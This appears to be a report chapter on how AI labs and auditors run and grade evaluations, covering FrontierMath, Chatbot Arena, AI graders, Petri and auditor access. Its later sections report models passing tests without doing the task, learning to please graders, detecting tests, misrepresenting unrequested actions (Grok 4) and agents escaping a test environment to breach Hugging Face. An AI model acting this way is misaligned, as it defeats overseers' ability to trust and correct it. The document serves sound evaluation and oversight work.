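The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public was different from the December preview that ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025) quotes OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou describing the released version as "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed.

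Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's tests, lists three other possible reasons: a more powerful harness, more computing power per problem, and a different selection of problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If the larger set included all 180, the added problems alone could not have lowered a score of 25 per cent below 15.5 per cent. A score of 25 per cent on the early set is 45 correct answers, which would be 15.5 per cent of 290 even if the model failed all 110 additions.

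The setup probably mattered more. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI's announcement of o3 gave two scores, one of 10 per cent or less and one of 25 per cent or more. Epoch AI did not know what produced the higher one. Glazer suggested some combination of extreme computing power, tools, a better harness and majority voting over many attempts, and was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Epoch AI's figure is close to OpenAI's lower score, which received much less attention.

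In later tests of GPT-5, reported in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a tenfold increase in the token budget raised the model's score only from 25 to 29 per cent. Repeated attempts had a larger effect, as GPT-5 solved 45 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 tries. A lab that submits its model's most common answer from many tries would gain less, because that answer can be wrong, but it could still gain a lot.

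Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems that Epoch AI used, so memorised answers should have raised Epoch AI's result as well, unless OpenAI had trained only the December version on them. The episode is better evidence that a lab which owns a test can run it privately, in a setup nobody else can use, and announce the result months before an outsider can measure anything.

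### How large a holdout has to be

If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, a comparison with the holdout might have exposed it, but only if the effect was large. Suppose a model's true score is 25 per cent and an evaluator compares 300 seen problems with 50 unseen ones. Chance alone will produce some gap between the two scores. The typical size of that gap, called its standard error, is

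√[p(1 − p)(1/n_seen + 1/n_unseen)] = √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/300 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 13 points. A lab could gain 39 extra correct answers on the 300 seen problems by memorising solutions, raising its score on them from 25 to 38 per cent, and the evaluator would have only an even chance of a significant result. That is because luck pushes the observed gap below the true one about half the time. To catch a cheat four times out of five, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 18.5 points.

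A larger holdout lowers both thresholds:

| Unseen problems (with 300 seen) | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 points | 18.5 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 14.0 points |
| 200 | 7.7 points | 11.1 points |
| 300 | 6.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Unlimited | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |

The improvement slows because the 300 seen problems also have sampling error. An evaluator who cannot afford more problems can instead split the same 350 evenly between seen and unseen, which lowers the smallest statistically significant gap from 13 points to about 9. The sponsor would then have to accept seeing only half the problems it paid for.

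FrontierMath's actual holdout in Tiers 1 to 3 is about as weak as the one in the example. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. Epoch AI correctly reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but at scores near 50 per cent, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant. If access to the solutions had really raised the score by 10 points, this comparison would have shown no significant difference roughly three times out of four.

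In Tier 4, by contrast, OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 50 per cent of those it did not, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 and 55 per cent. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs, five were in the holdout, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The result is reassuring, but the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide a modest benefit from access. An evaluator can check this by testing models from other labs. Those labs have had neither part of the set, so any gap in their models' scores reflects difficulty, and the evaluator can subtract it from the gap in OpenAI's.

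### Errors in questions that nobody could read

Secrecy also hid errors in FrontierMath. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent. In May 2026, it reported on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The revised version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. People had used the faulty test to compare models for a year and a half, and readers had no way to notice the errors.

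Publishing the problems would have helped, though perhaps not quickly. One of the ten public problems in Tiers 1 to 3 also contained an error, and several models had been correctly answering the question as written. Epoch AI fixed the error in January 2026, almost a year after the date on that version of the set.

The revised set has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Under the terms that Epoch AI published in 2025, OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned, and it still has exclusive access to a subset.

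Epoch AI has since found a way to publish questions without publishing answers by using problems that nobody has solved. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can verify. For a similar test built on Paul Erdős's problems, Epoch AI lists every known solution with its date. By the end of October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of these problems, all after the training-data cutoff of every tested model. Readers can inspect every question, and no model can have memorised a solution. The approach suits mathematics much better than dangerous capabilities, because no responsible evaluator would publish an unsolved problem in weapon design and invite solutions.

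### Choosing the best of many versions

A lab can game a test even when the questions are new, if it can choose which results to publish. Users of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, submit new questions every day. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, then converts the votes into a score for each AI model.

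*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model at the same time without publishing the scores. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the Arena.

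Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's ability, even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

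Arena's *Our Response* objects that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest of 27 scores with that much noise is about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true value.

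The Arena's other objections are stronger. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may use it. It also rejects the simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers chose the amount of variation themselves. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes reduce noise. It adds that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release.

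How quickly the lucky gain disappears depends on whether the Arena counts old votes along with new ones. The Arena promised to label a model's score provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, if the company tested more than 10 versions in parallel. If the Arena pools the new votes with 2,000 from before the release, half of the lucky gain will remain when the label comes off. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first replies ignored the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

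Private testing also gives a company more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. To measure the effect of such data, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI grader, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result still matters to anyone who runs a fixed test, because it shows that training on similar questions can double a score even if no test items leak.

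In a safety audit, a lab may prefer a low score on tests for dangerous abilities. It could test 27 versions of a model and show the auditor only the one that scored lowest. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the lab tested and obtain all of the scores.

### When a lab buys into the company that owns the test

Scale AI holds the questions for its private tests, so the tests depend on its independence from the labs it ranks, which include Meta. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta paid about $15 billion in June 2025 for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale, and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's AI research.

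Scale also agreed to test models for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. Developers could have Scale run the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government, which allows the same selective reporting as on the Arena.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). OpenAI stopped buying data from Scale within days of the deal. That is weak evidence about trust in the tests, because OpenAI had already been winding the work down and Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Scale continued to rank Meta's competitors. By its own count, it introduced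 15 benchmarks and published more than 450 evaluations in 2025. Governments also still work with Scale. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, presents results for 19 models on a test that Scale built with Singapore's media and technology regulator.

None of this suggests that Meta has seen the questions, and its non-voting shares give it no formal control. But Droege's assurance is hard to check because the tests are private. One indirect check is whether Meta's models do unusually well on Scale's tests compared with tests that other organisations hold. Labs and governments that rely on a private test set should also agree in advance what happens to the questions if the owner is sold, because the set loses its value once one developer has read it.

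### SecureBio's case for private questions

Evaluators have a stronger reason to keep biosecurity questions secret than mathematics questions, because a leaked question about making a pathogen more dangerous, together with its correct answer, could help someone do it.

SecureBio keeps a holdout set for its evaluations that it shares with no outside organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on the holdout with their scores on its other tasks, adds canary strings, and searches for tasks that have leaked publicly. When it runs the other private tasks for a lab, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only summary statistics. A lab that knew which questions its model had answered correctly could train the model to fail those questions without losing the underlying ability. SecureBio also forbids labs to train on any part of its tests, and says its procedures would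 protect against harmful misuse even if a lab broke that rule. OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath had no such safeguard in December 2024, when FrontierMath's holdout set was still unfinished.

SecureBio also limits its own secrecy. It withholds or redacts material that is hazardous or protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a reference set called BioTIER or consults academics, civil society and governments. Labs may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It has also promised to disclose which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

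These rules guard against the lab's influence better than against SecureBio's mistakes. Comparing a holdout with other tasks has the same statistical limits as it did for FrontierMath, so a small holdout will reveal only gross contamination. The held-out questions also reach the lab's servers when SecureBio tests the model, and the lab can keep them unless it agrees not to keep logs. Readers cannot check the biology either. Experts wrote FrontierMath too, and two in five of its problems needed correction. SecureBio could let a few outside biologists with suitable clearance review the questions and publish the error rate they find. It could also use a cryptographic commitment to prove that the questions they reviewed were the ones in the test.

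## The graders that decide what counts as a pass

Programs, people and AI models can all grade a model's answers, and each kind of grader makes different mistakes. A lab that owns the grader controls what counts as safe behaviour in its own audit and may have trained its model with a similar grader.

### Programs, people and AI models as graders

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with a stored one. This exact-match check suits most FrontierMath problems, but it can reject a correct answer over a stray space. A program test runs the model's code, so it accepts any solution that works. But a model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. Neither method can determine whether a model misled a user, because misleading statements have no fixed wording.

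People can judge such questions, but they often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three language-technology researchers compared 400 pairs of AI answers without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one of the three under quality rules it had set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 66.5 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.482, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Graders would probably agree more often about whether a model did something specific, such as deleting a file, than about which of two answers is better.

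Human grading is also slow. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, by the standards Epoch expects of people. They say this took more effort than most benchmarks require. An AI grader with a written marking scheme, or rubric, can read thousands of long answers cheaply, so evaluators use one for most open-ended tests.

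| Grader | Best suited to | Typical error | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match check | Answers with one correct form | Rejects a correct answer in another format | The answer key and the matching rule |
| Program test | Code and other work a computer can run | Passes work that only satisfies the tests | The tests and the model's full output |
| Human grader | Open-ended answers that need expertise | Disagrees with other human graders | The rubric and every grader's marks |
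| AI grader | Open-ended answers in large numbers | Misses unusual cases or favours a style | The rubric, the grader's exact version and a sample that people have labelled |

### How an AI grader reaches a verdict

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the model from Larkfield, the invented lab, tells users it has finished a task when it knows it has not. The auditor collects 1,000 transcripts of the model at work and then follows five steps:

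1. The auditor writes a rubric that defines the misbehaviour and covers borderline cases. It might say that an honest mistake about whether the work is complete does not count.
2. Software sends the grader one transcript at a time with the rubric, and asks for a verdict and the reasons for it.
3. A program collects the verdicts and calculates the share of transcripts that the grader flagged.
4. People who cannot see those verdicts label a sample of transcripts using the same rubric.
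5. The auditor compares the two sets of labels to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

The last step measures the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of transcripts with real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean transcripts that it clears. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between them. If 4 per cent of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a grader that clears everything is 96 per cent accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

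Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. At a rate of 4 per cent, people would have to read about 2,500 random transcripts to find 100 real cases. Reading only the transcripts the grader flagged would be faster, but it would leave out every case the grader missed, so the sensitivity would look perfect. Some evaluators plant known faults instead.

### Correcting the score for the grader's errors

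Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. They apply it to correct answers, and it works equally well for misbehaviour:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from the two ways a transcript can end up flagged. Either it contains misbehaviour and the grader catches it, or it is clean and the grader raises a false alarm:

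observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. Suppose the grader flags 4 per cent of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then

(0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.69 ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 per cent. Of the 1,000 transcripts, about 43 contain misbehaviour. The grader catches 30 of these, misses 13 and wrongly flags 10 clean ones.

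The correction is small here only because the grader's false alarms and misses nearly cancel. If its specificity were 0.96, false alarms alone would account for the whole 4 per cent, and the true rate would be zero. A small labelled sample cannot rule this out. If the grader wrongly flags 1 of 100 clean transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.95 to almost 1.

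Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the labelled sample. If people had labelled 500 clean transcripts and 100 with misbehaviour, the interval around Larkfield's 4.3 per cent would run from about 2 to 7 per cent. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the one an auditor would get by treating the grader as perfect.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every model. Suppose the auditor tests a second lab's model that misbehaves as often as Larkfield's but describes unfinished work in vaguer language. The grader catches only 40 per cent of the second model's misbehaviour, but the auditor does not know this and reuses the error rates measured on Larkfield's transcripts.

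| | Larkfield | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviour rate | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Grader's real sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Observed rate | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Corrected estimate, assuming a sensitivity of 0.70 | 4.3% | 2.5% |

The second model now appears to misbehave about 40 per cent less often than Larkfield's. The correction has widened the false gap between them from 1.3 percentage points to 1.9.

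Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. When another model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

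This happened because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures this ability and is zero for a grader that does no better than chance. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

Measuring the grader's errors separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the AI grader only to refine them. It put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ between models. For an audit, people must therefore label some transcripts from every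 model, which makes comparing labs more expensive.

### When OpenAI graded Anthropic's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 27 August. In those results, a grader made more mistakes on one lab's models than on another's.

The test was a version of StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards. It had 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations that used tricks such as translation or misleading instructions. An automated grader scored how harmful the answers were. The two Claude models did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI staff then read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that the grader's mistakes accounted for most of the gap.

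The grader tended to miss refusals that were tactful rather than blunt. In one example, a landlord asked for a professional way to turn away families with babies, elderly people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and suggested lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 suggested similar criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, but did not explicitly refuse, and the grader failed it. Such errors affected every model in the test but were more common for the Claude models.

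OpenAI disclosed these errors even though the uncorrected scores favoured its own models. No outsider could have discovered the errors without the transcripts. A check that covers only the answers marked as failures also misses any harmful answers that the grader passed.

A lab's own tools can also favour a competitor. In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had designed to make OpenAI's models break their instructions. The Claude models did very well. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the attacks targeted its own models.

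The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions designed to draw out false statements. They look very reliable if the rubric counts a refusal as a pass, and close to useless if it counts one as a failure. OpenAI described the refusals separately from the false answers, so readers can decide how to count them.

Anthropic's half of the exercise found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It found o3 the most robust, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving instructions for making drugs. Both labs had a commercial interest in the results, but the exchange subjected each lab's models to tests that the lab had not written, and gave OpenAI's grader answers in a style it handled badly.

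### Do AI graders favour related models?

An AI grader may give models from the same company higher scores than they deserve. This is difficult to measure, because those models may have earned the higher scores with better answers.

Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations using four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers. Judged by how much more support a grader gave its own family than the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi looked unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

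The researchers then kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. Yi's answers received 49.7 per cent of the available support from the Yi grader and 42.1 per cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed such an advantage, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7. The order of the answers had a larger effect. Swapping it changed the graders' choice of winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Evaluators can cancel the order effect by running every comparison in both orders, but this does not remove the preference for related models.

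A detailed rubric does not reliably remove a grader's bias toward related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias with a ratio that rises above 1 when a grader gives related models undeserved credit. GPT-5's ratio was 11.91 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although most of the ratios for smaller models were between 1 and 1.5. Llama Maverick's ratio was 0.72 on HealthBench, a medical test, which means it graded related models more harshly.

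Other experiments also found biases in both directions. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for the quality of the answers and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own work, while Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38 to +90 per cent depending on the grader, so an auditor cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard figure.

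Writing style may explain much of graders' preference for their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, which left no prose to recognise. Without labels showing who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Auditors should therefore remove model names from transcripts, which takes almost no effort.

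Self-preference could also distort comparisons between models and people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its work. If a lab used its own model to grade such tasks, and the model favoured its own output, the lab could wrongly conclude that the model had matched its staff.

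### Preference through shared training data

A grader can also favour a model from a different company if that model learned from the grader's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then graded head-to-head comparisons between the trained copies.

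The researchers measured by what percentage a student's win rate with its own teacher as grader exceeded its average across both teachers. The score would be 24 per cent, for example, if each student won 62 per cent of contests graded by its own teacher and 38 per cent of those graded by the other. The table gives results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
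|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the grader's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal, since scores between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. The main experiment also made the effect stronger by taking each student's training data entirely from one teacher. Mixing in other data reduced the effect proportionally, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

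The graders mostly could not identify their own students and did about as well as random guessing. A small program trained for the purpose told the three groups of students apart 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove these stylistic habits cut one pair's score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. In a separate test against human judgments, telling the grader to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

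These results make it harder to choose an independent grader. An auditor can avoid using Claude to grade Claude, but labs rarely disclose which models' output they trained on. Auditors could ask a lab for a list of those models and choose a grader that is not on it.

### When training teaches a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader misses some kinds of misbehaviour, training can make those kinds more common. A lab that uses the same grader in a safety test will then find little wrong. The grader's sensitivity has fallen only for that lab's model, as it did for the second lab in the worked example. Human labels from before the training would not show the change.

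A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives the example of a model that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after noticing a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

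To measure this habit, the researchers took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then took the same test, in which the model promises a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool but cannot finish the task without it.

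Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders supposedly reward completion | Broke the promise when graders supposedly reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand rate of promise-breaking fell from 24 to 9 per cent during training, but the other condition shows that the model's honesty depended increasingly on what it expected the grader to reward. An evaluator who had tested only under the right-hand condition would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

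The researchers also used coding-style choices to test pairs of authorities that did not include a grader. Those differences stayed small throughout training, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. It shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less.

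The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The method also works only if the invented documents changed what the model expects. Even so, the results weaken the common defence of lab-owned graders that a good score from a well-designed grader shows good behaviour. A model that seeks the grader's approval would score well even with an accurate grader, but might behave differently when it isn't being graded.

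An independent grader solves only part of this problem. If the auditor withholds it from the lab, the lab cannot train on its particular blind spots, but the model may still predict that safety tests reward honesty. Auditors therefore need to ask which graders the lab used in training, and to test the model in situations where good behaviour does not look like the rewarded answer.

### Petri, an open tool with labs' models as judges

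In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave in invented situations. Testers supply "seed instructions", each describing a scenario. Anthropic explains that an "auditor" model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript on traits such as deception or willingness to help with harmful requests.

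Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Its rubric is public, so anyone can criticize the grading, but any lab could also train a model to satisfy it.

Most of the remaining risk lies in the choice of judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from three judges from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each tested model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditor models, and the three judges scored all 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute figures depend on how many of the chosen scenarios invite misbehaviour.

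Averaging three judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. In a very different test, Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own company's models by an average of 6.7 points. If each judge did the same here, the average of the three scores would favour those models by about 2.2 points. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all get this advantage, but xAI, whose Grok 4 was also tested, would not, because none of the judges was an xAI model.

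Grok 4 did stand out for deceiving users. The score alone could not rule out a biased panel, but Anthropic also read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Outsiders can check a claim like this by reading the transcripts, whichever model did the scoring.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that it will "remain independent of any AI lab". Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AISI's red team, which tests models by attacking them. Anthropic therefore no longer controls the code or the default scenarios. But if users choose Claude, Gemini or GPT as the judge, a lab still controls the model that produces the verdicts.

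### When the grader changes between audits

A lab can replace or update the model behind a grader, and the scores may then change even if the tested model has not. If an update between two audits made the grader miss more misbehaviour, the auditor would wrongly report that the lab's model had improved.

Evaluators sometimes change graders openly. According to the reference page *Petri*, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, so all three had changed since *Petri 2.0*. A fair comparison between the two rounds would require the new judges to score the old transcripts. Sometimes the old grader is no longer available. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 in a later experiment because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5.

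The model can also change in the middle of a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. The same thing could happen to an evaluator who used Fable 5 as a grader in Claude Code. Transcripts of hacking or biology tests are full of material that the filters flag, so Opus 4.8, the weaker model, might grade the most dangerous cases.

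The best protection is to keep the human-labelled transcripts and run the grader on them again before each audit. Fiedler notes that this requires no new human labels when only the grader has changed. If the auditor keeps 50 transcripts that contain known misbehaviour, a fall in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.40 would cut the number caught from about 35 to 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. A fall from 35 to 30 would be much harder to distinguish from chance, so detecting smaller changes requires several hundred transcripts.

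An auditor could also download a grader with publicly available weights and keep a copy. The grader's owner could not change or withdraw that copy, and a second auditor could run the same version years later. The auditor would still have to measure the grader's errors on each new model, because a fixed grader can become less accurate as the models it grades misbehave in new ways.

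## What an auditor can check when the lab controls access to the model

An auditor can write its own questions, build its own harness and choose its own grader. But if the model is closed, the lab decides which version the auditor tests, how many questions it may send and whether it sees anything besides the answers.

### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends questions to the model and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, which may include logits (the raw scores behind the model's choice of each word) or activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). White-box access covers the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the architecture, the training data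 and the lab's development documents.

Other researchers define the levels of access differently. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, count being able to see all the model's activations as white-box access, even without the training data. An agreement that promises an auditor "white-box access" should therefore list exactly what the auditor will receive.

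Some models can detect when they are being tested, which is one argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and differently after release. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the model would detect those too. An auditor who could inspect the model's activations might see that it had detected the test.

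### What else only the lab can supply

Even full access to a finished model leaves out much of what an auditor needs to know:

| Material | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Whether a dangerous ability or habit appeared during training |
| Training data | Whether it contained the test questions, and what behaviour the lab rewarded |
| Logs of internal use | Whether the model misbehaved while the lab's own staff used it |
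| Incident records | What went wrong, and how the lab responded |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the lab follows its own safety procedures |

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late for some risks. A misaligned model might run itself inside the company without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor, long before release. Other risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case and recommends that outsiders examine how labs monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

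Labs sometimes share earlier versions of a model. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside testers of GPT-5 had secure access to early checkpoints. But the lab chooses which checkpoints to share, and an auditor without a full list cannot tell which ones are missing.

Outside investigators can depend heavily on the lab, as they did after a security breach in 2026. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught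 the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

### Measuring what access is worth

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and labs resist giving it. Goyal and colleagues compared the effect of giving an auditor more access with the effect of allowing more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, each on one of three tasks. They varied how far into the model a probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was, and ran each combination 64 times.

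The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

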